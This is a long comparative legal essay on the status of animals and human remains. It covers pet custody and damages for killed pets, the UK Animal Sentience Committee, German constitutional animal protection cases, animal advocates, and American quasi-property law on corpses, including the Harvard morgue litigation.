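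It is hard to measure how much difference these laws have made, because many couples settle and trial judges rarely publish their decisions about pets. Some judges were also reaching similar results before the statutes. In *Raymond v. Lachmann* (1999), a New York appeal court left an elderly cat called Lovey with the person he had lived with for four years, 22 years before the state legislature told judges to consider an animal's best interest. In October 2021, shortly before Spain's parliament passed its law, a Madrid judge made a separated couple jointly responsible for a dog called Panda, who was to live with each of them for a month at a time. The main effect of the statutes may therefore have been to make all judges consider what some were already willing to do.

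The tests probably help the main carer more than they help judges reach an independent view of what the animal needs. An animal cannot tell a judge which home it prefers, so the evidence is about who fed it, walked it and took it to the vet. British Columbia's list works this way, as does a new Illinois law that lets judges consider daily caregiving, the stability and safety of each home, and the animal's age and vulnerability. If the main carer is also the owner, the test gives the same result as property law. The result changes when one partner bought the dog and the other looked after it, which must be fairly common.

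In the rulings above, the animal's interest had its clearest independent effect when it prevented a division that would have suited the humans. The Nuremberg husband would have been content with two dogs, and the Brussels couple could have alternated every six months. Versailles is the exception, because a garden was the deciding factor in who got the dog.

In its new *Companion Animal Custody Equity Act*, the Illinois General Assembly found that existing law let judges consider an animal's well-being mainly in divorce cases. From 1 January 2027, judges will also be able to consider it in disputes between unmarried people, and to make temporary custody and visitation orders. Proof of purchase, such as a breeder's receipt, will therefore matter less when unmarried couples separate.

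Black would go further and recognise a third class of property, "specialty", alongside land and personal belongings. It would cover pets and frozen embryos, over which separating couples have similar disputes. She argues that once the law classes something as a personal belonging, the owner's rights to exclude others, to transfer it and to destroy it follow automatically. But the American legislators who wrote the pet custody laws kept pets as property and changed the rule for dividing them, without creating a new class. Black's proposal would also require changing that rule.

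### The price of a dead dog

When someone negligently kills a pet in the United States, the owner can usually recover its market value but nothing for grief. In *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013), the Supreme Court of Texas refused to compensate a dog's owner for sentimental value after an animal shelter put the dog down by mistake. The law firm Venable (2025) notes that pets are property in all 50 states and that most states do not award damages for distress over negligent harm to property.

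There are exceptions, mainly for deliberate or very bad conduct. A Florida appeal court upheld a $13,000 jury award to owners whose dog was burned so badly that it had to be put down, and a California court allowed damages for distress after a man hit a dog with a bat. A Tennessee statute lets an owner recover up to $5,000 for the loss of a pet's companionship if the pet was on the owner's property or under the owner's control.

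In *Corso v. Crawford Dog & Cat Hospital* (1979), a New York judge tried to change the result by changing the legal status of pets. A woman had arranged a funeral for her poodle, opened the casket and found a dead cat. The judge declared that a pet is not just a thing but occupies "a special place" between a person and personal property, and awarded her $700. New York's appeal courts nevertheless kept treating pets as personal property and refusing damages for distress when someone negligently killed one.

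The question came up again after 4 July 2023, when Nan DeBlase was walking her son Trevor's dachshund, Duke, in Brooklyn. They were more than halfway across a crossing when a driver went through a stop sign and turned left towards them. She ran for the pavement, and the car killed Duke, who was still on his lead. She and Trevor claimed $1,500 for the dog, $479.84 for vets' bills, and damages for their distress.

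New York law does not normally compensate people for the shock of seeing someone else hurt. It makes an exception for a person in the "zone of danger", whom the same negligence put at risk, who sees an immediate family member die or suffer serious injury. In 2021 the state's highest court extended "immediate family" to a grandmother, persuaded by legal recognition, changing social attitudes and common sense. In *DeBlase v Hill* (2025), Judge Aaron Maslow applied the same considerations to the dog in the case, Duke. He cited New York's pet trusts and its 2021 law on pets in divorce, whose sponsors had written that many families see pets as "the equivalent of children". He also mentioned a survey in which about 75% of hotels called themselves pet friendly.

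A rule about dividing property between spouses thus became part of the argument for compensating a pedestrian. This is better evidence that a special status can spread from one field of law to another than the German or Dutch rulings on compensation provide. But Maslow allowed such claims only when a negligent driver killed a pet on a lead held by the claimant and also put the claimant in danger. Trevor, who owned Duke but was not there, lost his claim for distress. Nan's claim could go ahead, with the amount left for a later trial.

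Nine organisations, including the American Kennel Club and several veterinary associations, had asked the judge to reject the claim. They predicted that damages for grief would raise the price of treatment, so that fewer people could afford it and vets would put down more animals. Maslow replied that surgery does not involve cars and puts clients in no danger. The limits on the ruling answer the worry about cost. But requiring a lead fits badly with the reasoning that affection makes a dog part of the family, since a parent does not have to be holding a child's hand to claim.

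The lead did help the judge distinguish earlier decisions. In one, nothing showed that a dog called Coco had been on a lead when a car crushed her, and in another, a hired dog walker was holding the lead. In 2001 the court that hears appeals from Brooklyn upheld the dismissal of the claim about Coco, after a trial judge ruled that the zone of danger rule applied only to relatives who are persons. An appeal against Maslow's decision was already under way in 2025, according to Vet Candy's *New York judge declares dog an immediate family member*.

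His reasoning suffered a setback on 25 November 2026, when the Third Department, the appeal court for another part of the state, decided *Gross v Erreyes*. According to the New York Appellate Digest's summary, a car had mounted the kerb and killed a dog whose owner was walking it on the pavement. The court rejected the owner's claim for the distress of seeing his pet hurt, but let him sue for having feared for his own life, which had left him with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. That claim does not depend on the dog's legal status. Nan DeBlase had also said that she feared the car would hit her, so she might have recovered something even if Duke had counted as property. Calling him family adds compensation for grief, which the Third Department has now refused to award.

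### Spain's claim for grief

Spain settled the same question by statute when Law 17/2021 added Article 333 bis to the Civil Code. When someone's wrongful act kills a pet or seriously harms its physical or mental health, the compensation must cover moral damages. The owner and anyone who lives with the animal can claim them, even if they did not see the accident and were not in danger. Under this rule Trevor DeBlase would have had a claim, and so would his mother if she shared a home with Duke. The claim may still be subject to an international limit, as the case of the dog lost on the way from Buenos Aires showed.

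Article 333 bis sets no amount. French and Belgian courts have made such awards for much longer, and without a scale the amounts vary widely. In 1962 France's Court of Cassation held that the death of a horse could cause its owner an emotional loss that deserves compensation beyond the market price. In 2016 a court in Liège awarded €500 for a dog, while insisting that losing a dog is not like losing a human being. Other French and Belgian courts have awarded a symbolic €1. Bernet Kempers remarks on an award of €3,048.98 for a horse, which is 20,000 French francs converted into euros.

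The Spanish article specifies who can claim and for what, so it would work equally well in a code that still classed animals as things. Similarly, the French judges of 1962 needed no declaration about animal sentience.

### Who benefits

Critics can fairly object that all this protects owners' feelings rather than animals. They are right about damages, which go to the owners after the animal is dead. The veterinary associations in the Brooklyn case made this an argument about welfare, saying that paying for grief puts human interests above those of pets. Maslow answered that liability would make drivers more careful around dogs on leads. This seems weak, because a driver who ignores a stop sign already risks killing the person holding the lead.

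The objection is less convincing in cases of separation. A dog that stays with the partner who walks it, or with the other dogs it knows, benefits whatever the judge's reasons. But it benefits only if the couple disagree, because nobody represents the animal and, in most places, a couple who agree can send it wherever they like. Spain has a partial remedy. Spouses who divorce by agreement must settle what happens to their pets, and if the agreement would seriously harm an animal's welfare, the judge must order other measures. This is the only rule described here that lets a judge act for the animal against the wishes of both owners, though it depends on the judge noticing the problem in the papers.

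The other complaint is that these laws reach only pets, which is nearly true. Alaska and New Hampshire wrote "animal" rather than "pet", and the French award of 1962 concerned a horse. But Spain's right to moral damages covers only companion animals, and a farming couple who divorce in New York will divide their herd by its value. Most of these rules grew out of human attachment to particular animals, and few people feel that for a hen. New York's traffic law instead protects some farm animals but not pets. Drivers must take care not to hit a "domestic animal" in someone's charge, which the law defines as sheep, cattle and goats, and Maslow had to concede that this excluded a dachshund.

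## Public duties to animals and who can enforce them

Few people grieve for a hen, and couples do not go to court over who keeps one. A hen's protection comes almost entirely from public law, through statutes against cruelty and rules on housing, transport and slaughter. The state enforces these whether or not anyone is fond of the animal. In 2025 the Max Planck Institute counted 152 countries that prohibit cruelty to animals, 79 of which have more comprehensive protection laws.

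Such laws can override an owner. The German cruelty offence protects the animal's welfare rather than the owner's property, so the owner's consent is no defence. In one of Aiwanger's teaching cases, a man moves into a flat and leaves 46 dogs behind in his house, where some of them eat wallpaper and furniture. He is guilty even though he owns all the dogs. Official vets can also step in without a prosecution. In another of Aiwanger's cases, adapted from a 2019 ruling in Münster, vets ordered a farmer who kept 24 cows tethered to let them out for at least two hours a day between June and September. The order was lawful under the ordinary rules on keeping animals.

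All this depends on officials who are willing to act, and Aiwanger describes a wide gap between German law and its enforcement. Inspections are rare and usually announced in advance, state agencies lack money and legal expertise, and penalties are low compared with what the law allows. He also considers it a structural problem that animals usually have no representative. A farmer can go to court over an order he finds too strict, but if the vet never issues one, usually nobody can complain on behalf of the cows.

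Reformers have tried to correct this imbalance. Britain set up a committee to check on ministers, Germany added animal protection to its constitution, and the Swiss canton of Zurich appointed a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases.

### The British committee

While the UK belonged to the EU, Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union required it to pay full regard to animal welfare when making policy in certain fields. That obligation lapsed with Brexit and was replaced by the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Notes* (2022), the Act recognises that animals are sentient beings and creates an "accountability mechanism". But no section of the Act declares that animals are sentient. The closest it comes is the phrase "animals as sentient beings" in the provisions on a new Animal Sentience Committee.

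The Act covers all vertebrates except humans, and also cephalopod molluscs, such as octopuses and squid, and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters and prawns. The bill originally covered only vertebrates, but Defra, the environment department, had commissioned a review of the evidence from a London School of Economics team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The team reported in November 2021.

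Birch's team drew up eight criteria for sentience, including whether an animal has receptors that detect injury, whether it weighs the risk of injury against a reward, and whether it guards or tends a wound. The researchers reviewed some 300 studies for evidence on each criterion. The evidence was strongest for octopuses, and strong for true crabs. Scientists had studied some other groups much less, but the team recommended treating all cephalopods and decapods as sentient without waiting for proof about every family. The government amended its bill to cover them. Better Deal for Animals (2021), a campaign for the legislation, welcomed the amendment for bringing the bill into line with the scientific consensus. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve.

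The committee may report on any policy that the UK government is making or carrying out, except on matters devolved to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It considers whether the government is having "all due regard" to how the policy might harm animal welfare. The legal scholar Joshua Jowitt (2022) points out in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* that the committee may scrutinise policies but does not have to. The Act does not define "due regard", so the committee may have a large say in what the phrase requires. Its recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, a requirement that comes from Article 13.

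Once the committee publishes a report, the Secretary of State has three months to lay a response before Parliament, not counting longer recesses. The response can reject every recommendation. The Act requires ministers to respond to the committee's findings on whether they had due regard to animal welfare, but does not require them to have due regard to it. The committee cannot delay or cancel a policy, and the Secretary of State appoints its members. If a minister refused to respond, someone could probably ask a court to enforce the deadline, but they would win only a written reply.

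### Ten reports and ten replies

The Animal Sentience Committee lists ten reports, on subjects ranging from XL Bully dogs to the Online Safety Act. The government had replied to all ten by September 2026, but some replies were late. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Animal Sentience Committee regarding their two new reports* (2026) gives 8 and 9 July as the deadlines for replies on lead ammunition and glue traps, and the replies are dated 31 July and 7 September. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act sets no penalty for late replies.

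Some of the committee's reports recommended no changes. One concerned a law that allows bans on domestic advertising of cruel animal attractions abroad. The committee was satisfied with it, and in Defra's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2024) ministers said they were pleased.

The Animal Sentience Committee's report on lead ammunition came too late to affect the main decision. Ministers decided to restrict lead shot and some lead bullets in June 2025, the committee reported on 12 March 2026, and the regulations came into force on 1 April. The UK's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026) mostly "notes" the committee's views. The committee worried that a three-year transition period might be too short for people who use lead ammunition to put down livestock. The government replied that it had already extended the period for bullets from 18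 months to three years after a consultation by the Health and Safety Executive.

Glue traps are sticky boards that hold rats and mice until they die or someone kills them. A 2022 Act bans their use in England except under licence, but shops may still sell them. The Animal Sentience Committee recommended banning sales across the UK. In the UK government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026), ministers see merit in the idea and say it is "being considered". They want to wait for evidence from Scotland, where a ban on sale and use took effect on 1 July 2026, and they note that banning sales in England would need a new Act. The Scottish government had requested and obtained the exemption from the UK's internal market rules that its ban needed.

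The Animal Sentience Committee's most ambitious report (2025) was about enforcement. It described resources for enforcement as an essential part of due regard and made sixteen recommendations. In its *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2025), Defra refused to set minimum resources for local authorities or to create a central enforcement body, which it said would be "costly and slow to implement". But it agreed to develop a standard set of data on farm enforcement and planned to start auditing local authorities. The campaign group Animal Equality reports that the government will publish data on breaches of farm welfare law from 2026.

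The reform of enforcement data is the closest thing to a policy change that followed a report. But Defra replied less than four months after the report and described the reform as already under way, so the committee may have encouraged the work without causing it. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked how effective the department's engagement with the reports had been. The minister Angela Eagle (2026), in *Animal Sentience Committee*, answered that recommendations "are considered" where appropriate, but did not assess how effective the engagement had been.

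On the published record, no minister has reversed a decision because of the committee. However, the committee also meets officials while they are still working on a policy, and if a civil servant dropped a bad idea after such a meeting, the replies would not show it. That kind of influence is quite plausible, but nobody outside government can measure it.

### Lobsters and boiling water

A charity brought about the clearest practical consequence of the Act so far. England's Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing Regulations 2015 prohibit killing an animal in a way that causes avoidable pain, distress or suffering, and one part of them covers invertebrates. Restaurants kept boiling lobsters alive despite this. According to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025), the government initially thought that recognising decapods as sentient would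 change nothing for restaurants.

The Animal Law Foundation, a legal charity, thought this position unlawful. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarises the charity's argument. Parliament has recognised that lobsters are sentient, so boiling one alive causes suffering. Death by boiling can take several minutes, while a competent cook can split a lobster lengthwise in no more than ten seconds. The suffering is therefore avoidable, and the 2015 regulations already prohibit avoidable suffering. The Foundation made this argument in a letter to Defra, signed by more than 50 charities, academics, scientists and celebrities, and was ready to go to court.

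The government gave way in December 2025, when Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025) promised guidance on killing decapods that would make clear that "live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". But no court has ruled on the question, and local authorities would have to enforce the rule in individual kitchens. On 31 March 2026, Eagle told Parliament in *Cephalopods and Shellfish* that the guidance was still "under development". In July the foundation asked the Welsh government to issue its own guidance.

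Even the government's advisers have disagreed about the law. A month after the strategy relied on the killing regulations to rule out boiling, Meredith and Hawkins (2026), two members of the Animal Sentience Committee, wrote that those regulations "do not include cephalopods and decapods". Their own table of definitions lists one schedule as covering invertebrates, so the foundation's reading seems better.

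The duty to avoid needless pain was older than the Act, which did not amend it. But the Act made it much harder for the government to deny that a lobster can feel pain. The status clause mattered here because it settled a disputed fact on which an existing rule depended. Birch's review might have settled it without legislation, but a charity that threatens to sue is in a stronger position when it can cite Parliament. It also helped that the rule bound everyone who kills an animal, because the foundation could then accuse the government of misreading a legal duty rather than of neglecting a recommendation.

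As Meredith and Hawkins complain, the new status has not automatically extended to other statutes. The table shows how five British laws treat the two groups.

| Law | Octopuses and squid | Crabs and lobsters |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Covered | Covered |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006, on cruelty and care | Not covered | Not covered |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Covered | Not covered |
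| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Veterinary Medicines Regulations | Covered | Covered |

A researcher therefore needs a licence for a painful experiment on an octopus but not for one on a crab. Meredith and Hawkins want every law to adopt the 2022 definition. They made this proposal in a letter rather than a formal report, so the government has no duty to reply. Ministers could extend the Animal Welfare Act to decapods by regulation, without a new Act, but have not done so. In *Animal Experiments*, Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, promised a "phased approach" to protecting decapods used in experiments.

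### Animals in the German constitution

Courts had a bigger role in Germany. Article 20a of the Basic Law, the German constitution, obliges the state to protect "the natural foundations of life", and in 2002 parliament added the words "and animals". The Basic Law guarantees freedom of research, art and religion and does not expressly allow ordinary statutes to restrict them, so only another constitutional value can limit them. Before 2002, a scientist or artist whose work would harm an animal could rely on the constitution, while the animal's defenders could rely only on a statute.

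Vetter, Boros and Ózsvári (2020), in *Penal Sanctioning of Zoophilia in Light of the Legal Status of Animals*, report that campaigners' main reason for seeking constitutional protection of animals is that it gives both sides of a dispute a constitutional argument. Their comparison of fifteen European countries found some such protection in five, but its scope varied widely. Sweden's provision concerned violent films aimed at minors, while Switzerland's covered matters from animal experiments to slaughter.

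According to Aiwanger, provisions like Article 20a can justify limits on human rights and guide judges who interpret ordinary statutes. They also oblige the legislature to promote animal welfare, but no one can go to court to enforce that obligation. In Brazil, by contrast, animal protection organisations can invoke a constitutional provision on the environment to challenge a statute.

Constitutional protection for animals can still be outweighed by other interests. A professor at the University of Bremen had been experimenting on macaques since 1998. He implanted electrodes in their brains, secured them in a chair and gave them water only as a reward for correct responses during the experiment. The authorities in Bremen eventually refused to renew his licence because they considered the experiments ethically unjustifiable. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court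 for such disputes, ruled in the professor's favour. The judges reasoned that research need not have a practical use and that the scientific importance of these experiments outweighed the monkeys' suffering.

The cases about hens went better for the animals, although the biggest victory came before the constitutional change. In 1990 the government of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down a federal ordinance on battery cages. The court did so in 1999, mainly because the cages were too small to meet the requirements of the Animal Protection Act, an ordinary statute.

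In 2006 the federal government allowed a new, somewhat larger kind of cage meant for small groups. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate challenged that ordinance too, and the Constitutional Court ruled on 12 October 2010. The ministry had to consult an expert commission on animal protection before issuing such rules, but it did so only after it had effectively made up its mind. The court held that this was not a real consultation, and that the failure violated Article 20a because the legislature had created the commission's role as a way to carry out the constitutional duty. The court did not decide whether the cages themselves were acceptable. The ordinance could stay in force only until the end of March 2012, and Germany later agreed to phase out the cages by the end of 2025, with an extension to 2028 for hardship cases.

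As with lead ammunition in Britain, the German expert body gave its views after ministers had made their choice. The British government thanked its committee and carried on, but a court struck down the German ordinance. Although ministers in both countries were free to reject the advice, German ministers had a duty to seek it before deciding, and a state government could ask a court to enforce that duty.

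Article 20a also influenced the treatment of male chicks. Laying breeds produce as many male chicks as female ones, but the males lay no eggs and grow too little meat to be worth rearing. German hatcheries killed about 45 million of them in 2012, usually in a shredder. In December 2013 a veterinary authority ordered a hatchery to stop killing them. The Animal Protection Act forbids harming an animal "without good reason", and the hatchery argued that it had an economic reason.

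On 13 June 2019, the Federal Administrative Court read the statute in the light of Article 20a and ruled that the economic interest in cheaper eggs was not by itself a good reason to kill male chicks, because the practice denied them any value of their own from the start. Yet the hatchery won its case, and the killing could continue for the time being. Engineers were close to a method of determining a chick's sex inside the egg, and the judges thought it unreasonable to make hatcheries start rearing millions of male chicks just before the new method arrived.

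Parliament passed a law in 2021 that banned the killing of day-old chicks from 1 January 2022, and a further rule from 2024 limits how late in incubation a hatchery may destroy a male embryo. The ministry responsible had wanted to end the practice for years, so the court's ruling was not the only reason for the ban. But the ruling removed the hatcheries' main legal argument and left them with only temporary permission.

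The constitutional clause is therefore the most likely to have produced decisions that would not otherwise have been made. The 2010 ruling is the strongest example because the judges based it on Article 20a itself. The chick ruling is a weaker example because the statute's "good reason" test was much older than the clause, and judges might have come to read it more strictly anyway as attitudes changed. However, the lower courts had ruled for the hatchery, finding that its economic interest was a good enough reason.

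A public authority had to start each of these cases, by refusing or forbidding something or by going to the Constitutional Court. Only the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask that court to review a law in the abstract. Even they may wait years for a decision. The state of Berlin challenged the federal rules on keeping pigs in 2019, and the case was still pending when Aiwanger taught his course in summer 2026.

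### Article 13 and the slaughter cases

Article 13, the EU treaty clause that recognizes animals as sentient beings, also depends on governments, and it has mostly helped governments that already wanted to protect animals.

EU law generally requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. It makes an exception for religious slaughter but lets member states adopt stricter rules. The Belgian region of Flanders did so, requiring stunning even in religious slaughter, though of a kind that does not itself kill the animal. Jewish and Muslim organisations objected that this violated their freedom of religion. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the approach. It treated animal welfare as an objective of general interest under Article 13, gave member states broad discretion and found the requirement proportionate.

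The organisations then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which also ruled against them, in 2024. That court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not mention animals but allows limits on religious practice to protect "public morals". Because the judges interpret the Convention in the light of changes in society, they accepted that public morals could include concern for animals. They reached much the same result without a sentience clause, so it is doubtful how much Article 13 contributed in 2020.

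Neither court said that Flanders had to require stunning. Another government that allows slaughter without stunning can rely on the same discretion, and on Article 13's wording on religious rites. Article 13 also did not help the owner of Mona, the lost dog that the Court of Justice counted as baggage.

### A lawyer for the animals

The obvious remedy for an animal's lack of a representative is to appoint one, as Zurich did in 1992. Whenever the canton prosecuted someone for mistreating an animal, an official advocate could read the file, question witnesses and appeal against the outcome, much as a lawyer for a human victim could. The animals remained property throughout, and the office did not depend on any declaration about their status.

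The last holder, Antoine Goetschel, handled about 150 to 200 cases a year. In his most famous case, he represented a pike, by then dead, that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land. Goetschel argued that the struggle was cruel, but the court acquitted the angler in early 2010. The case helped opponents of a national scheme, which was about to go to a vote.

On 7 March 2010, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require animal advocates in every canton, by about 70% to 30%. Farmers' organisations opposed it, as did the federal government, which considered the existing law sufficient. Supporters had pointed out that prosecutions were common in Zurich, which had an advocate, while some cantons recorded hardly any. This does not show that the advocate caused the difference, because Zurich is the most populous canton and may already have taken cruelty seriously. Bern also came to prosecute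 many cases without an advocate, after setting up a specialist police unit. A fair test would compare the number of cases per inhabitant, and preferably the sentences, before and after Zurich created the office.

Zurich's own advocate did not last much longer than the campaign. When a new federal code of criminal procedure took effect in 2011, the canton transferred the advocate's right to take part in cruelty cases to its veterinary office. That office is a government department, and it may be defending its own earlier failure to inspect.

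Connecticut has a more modest version. After a man who had killed a dog called Desmond avoided a conviction by completing a rehabilitation programme, the state legislature passed Public Act 16-30, known as Desmond's Law, in 2016. In a case about the welfare or custody of a cat or dog, the judge may appoint a volunteer, either a lawyer or a supervised law student, as an advocate. Formally, the advocate represents "the interests of justice" rather than the animal, so the court doesn't have to decide whether a dog can be a client. The advocate can investigate, attend hearings and make recommendations, which the judge can ignore, but cannot appeal as the Zurich advocate could.

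Both models apply only once someone else has brought a case, so they are of little use when the authorities do nothing or license a farm they should have refused. German law makes this hard to challenge because a claimant must normally show that an official decision has violated the claimant's own rights. A neighbour bothered by the smell of a pig farm, for example, has no right to better conditions for the pigs.

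Some German states have created an exception for animal welfare associations that they officially recognise. Bremen was the first, in 2007, and eight other states later passed similar laws, although North Rhine-Westphalia let its law expire at the end of 2018. These laws let an association go to court over a breach of animal protection law without claiming any injury to itself. In some states it can ask a court to annul a permit, while in others it can only get a declaration that the authority acted unlawfully, which may come after the animals are dead.

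Opponents had predicted many lawsuits, but associations have brought few. Court cases are expensive, and an association that loses has to pay the other side's costs. Defenders of the right to sue say that the possibility of a lawsuit makes officials more careful. This is difficult to prove but may well be true, since the threat of a lawsuit seems to have been enough in the case of the lobsters. The Greens had asked for such a right in 1990, when the Bundestag declared that animals are not things, and the states that adopted it left that declaration unchanged.

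## Dead bodies as quasi-property in American courts

Relatives are often willing to go to court over a dead body, but for centuries English law gave them almost nothing to claim. In 1644 the jurist Sir Edward Coke wrote that a buried corpse belongs to no one. William Blackstone repeated the rule in the 1760s, in a treatise that American lawyers kept using long after independence. Taking a corpse from its grave was therefore not theft, although taking the shroud was. *Unearthing the Origins of Quasi-Property Status* (Alix Rogers, 2020) quotes a complaint from 1832 that body snatchers risked only a fine and imprisonment, while stealing a dead sheep was a capital crime.

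The rule that no one can own a corpse may rest on mistakes. According to *Salvation from the Purgatory Between Personhood and Property*, by the law student Harris Burton (2026), Coke relied on a false etymology that derived "cadaver" from the Latin for "flesh given to worms". Blackstone seems to have misread a 1614 case. The judges held that a corpse cannot own anything, which is a different question from whether anyone can own a corpse.

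In England, church courts at least supervised burials in consecrated ground. America never had church courts, so relatives there depended on the criminal law, which did little for them. Grave robbers supplied medical schools with bodies to dissect, mostly from the burial grounds of the poor and of Black Americans. Vermont made grave robbing a crime in 1804. Between 1820 and 1840 its prosecutors brought seven indictments, while the state's medical students probably used at least 400 bodies, of which the law provided one or two a year. Civil law did little for relatives either. As late as 1868, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the only claim for digging up a body was for trespass on the land.

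### How relatives gained a right

In 1853 New York City had to clear a graveyard to widen Beekman Street. A daughter asked for money to rebury her father, and the court asked a lawyer, Samuel Ruggles, to report on the law. Ruggles argued that because America had no church courts, ordinary courts had authority over the dead, and that the next of kin had a right to choose a burial place and protect the remains. In 1856 the court accepted his report and awarded the daughter $100, but the report left largely unresolved Coke's rule that no one owns a corpse.

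Lawyers usually trace the idea that a corpse is quasi-property to *Pierce v. Proprietors of Swan Point Cemetery*, which the Supreme Court of Rhode Island decided in 1872. Whiting Metcalf had been buried for thirteen years in a plot he had bought. His widow then moved his body to another part of the cemetery, and his daughter sued to have it moved back. The widow's lawyers replied that a judge could order this only to protect a property right, and that a corpse is not property. Judge Potter accepted that a body is not property in the ordinary sense, but he called it "a sort of quasi property", to which certain people have rights because they also have duties towards it. He said that whoever has charge of the body holds it as a "sacred trust" for family and friends. The daughter won, and the new classification clearly affected the outcome, because it answered the objection that the court had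 no power to act.

Rogers found that the idea had appeared the year before Potter used it, in an Ohio case that lawyers had since forgotten. After Emily Thilman died in 1870, a women's medical college kept her body for dissection and held a sham funeral with a coffin full of timber, straw and carpet. Her husband sued, and the judge suggested that the right to a body might be called quasi-property. Legal journals reprinted a report of the case, and the daughter's lawyers cited it in Rhode Island.

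Some judges went further and called the body property. In *Larson v. Chase* (1891), a case about an unauthorised dissection, the Supreme Court of Minnesota reasoned that a body is property "in the broadest and most general sense of the term" because the law gives relatives exclusive control of it. An Indiana court had said much the same in 1859, although that dispute was about a gravedigger who had broken a city ordinance. Burton calls the Indiana ruling the only one of its kind, but this overlooks *Larson*, which is a much better precedent for families whose relatives' bodies have been cut up without permission. Few courts followed either ruling. A student wrote in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1896 that treating a corpse as property "shocks the sensibilities of the average man", and by 1920 American courts almost unanimously preferred quasi-property.

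Rogers points to the Civil War to explain the American rule. The usual explanation is that someone had to do the work of church courts, which America lacked, but she objects that it had lacked them since colonial times, so their absence cannot explain a change in the 1870s. The war killed more than 600,000 people, many of them far from home. Families hired detectives to find bodies and paid embalmers to preserve them for the railway journey. One embalmer, Thomas Holmes, treated over 4,000 soldiers at $100 each. Strangers were handling the dead for money, sometimes badly or fraudulently, so people came to expect the courts to intervene.

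This account fits the timing, but the evidence is circumstantial. Rogers quotes no judge who gave the war as a reason, and *Pierce* was a family dispute over a man who had died in 1856. The link between the Ohio and Rhode Island cases is much better documented.

### What relatives can claim

Lawyers often call the relatives' entitlement the right of sepulchre, meaning the right to bury one's dead. It lets them possess the body for burial or other disposal, control some uses of it, and keep other people from interfering. The table compares this right with ordinary ownership.

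| Power or remedy | Owner of an ordinary thing | Next of kin of a dead person |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | For any lawful purpose | For burial or other disposal |
| Sale | Yes | No |
| Theft charge if someone takes it | Yes | Generally no, though other offences may apply |
| Conversion (a claim for wrongful taking or use) | Yes | No |
| Compensation under the Constitution if the government takes it | Yes | No |
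| Damages for distress | Usually no | Yes |

The rule on theft still produces odd results. In a 2016 California case, someone who had stolen nine urns holding the ashes of eleven people could face nine counts of theft, one for each urn, and none for the ashes.

A claimant must prove that someone interfered with the right to immediate possession of the body and that this caused mental anguish. New York courts generally presume the anguish, so most disputes are about interference. Families who got the body back usually lose unless its condition was appalling.

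Judges have drawn this line in surprising places. In *Shipley v. City of New York* (2015), medical examiners had kept a teenager's brain without telling his parents. New York's highest court held that returning the body was enough, even though the family had to hold a second burial to satisfy their religion. Yet a lower New York court allowed a claim against a nursing home that had returned a man's body after leaving him for five hours in a room like a supply closet, dirty, with his hands and feet bound and a tube still in his throat. In Michigan, a family whose relative's body had badly decomposed had no claim for mutilation, because nobody had cut it. A federal appeals court rejected a mother's claim against officials who had shown photographs of her dead son at a public meeting about gangs, because they had not touched his body.

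A claim can also fail because there is no identifiable body. About 1,100 victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 left no trace that anyone could identify. Relatives asked New York City to move finely sifted debris from a landfill to a cemetery. A federal judge expressed great sympathy but held in 2008 that nobody can have even quasi-property in "an undifferentiated mass of dirt".

A leading American textbook on civil wrongs calls quasi-property a fiction "likely to deceive no one but a lawyer" and argues that courts are really compensating relatives for their feelings. Rogers disagrees, because a sepulchre claim depends on what someone did to the body. The claimant does not strictly have to meet the requirements for ordinary distress claims, such as having been close to the event, which have defeated many owners of dead pets. Courts can also order people to return remains, which a payment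 for distress cannot replace.

### The Harvard morgue

The criminal and civil cases over the Harvard morgue treated the same remains differently. Federal prosecutors charged Cedric Lodge, the morgue's manager, and his customers under a statute on moving stolen goods across state lines, which generally requires goods worth at least $5,000. The remains had a value because collectors were paying for them. One buyer sent the Lodges more than $37,000, including $1,000 for what he labelled "head number 7". Lodge was sentenced to eight years in prison and his wife Denise to a year and a day. Katrina Maclean, who bought two dissected faces from Lodge for $600, got two years, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Massachusetts woman sentenced for selling body parts stolen from Harvard morgue* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice reported that another member of the network was sentenced to 72 months.

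The trial judge, Kenneth Salinger, dismissed the families' civil suits in February 2024 because of a statutory immunity unrelated to quasi-property. The immunity comes from the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a 1968 model law that encourages people to donate their bodies and organs and that every state has adopted in some version. It depends on good faith, which means an honest belief, without malice or any plan to defraud or take unfair advantage, and the person suing has to prove that good faith was missing. Insurance Journal's *Citing Immunity Law, Judge Tosses Body Parts Theft Claims Against Harvard* (2024) summarizes Salinger's reasoning that the families had not alleged that anyone at the university except Lodge knew about the thefts.

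The families had little way of knowing what Harvard knew. Rhode Island PBS's *Is Harvard Responsible For the Alleged Sale of Body Parts* reports their complaint that the court dismissed the case before they could obtain evidence from the university. Cornell's medical school supported Harvard on appeal and called broad immunity essential.

On 6 October 2025 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the Act covers the whole process up to burial or cremation, rejecting the families' argument that the immunity ends once a school has finished using a body. The duty to treat the remains with dignity therefore lasts just as long, and the Act protects a school only if it has tried in good faith to meet that duty.

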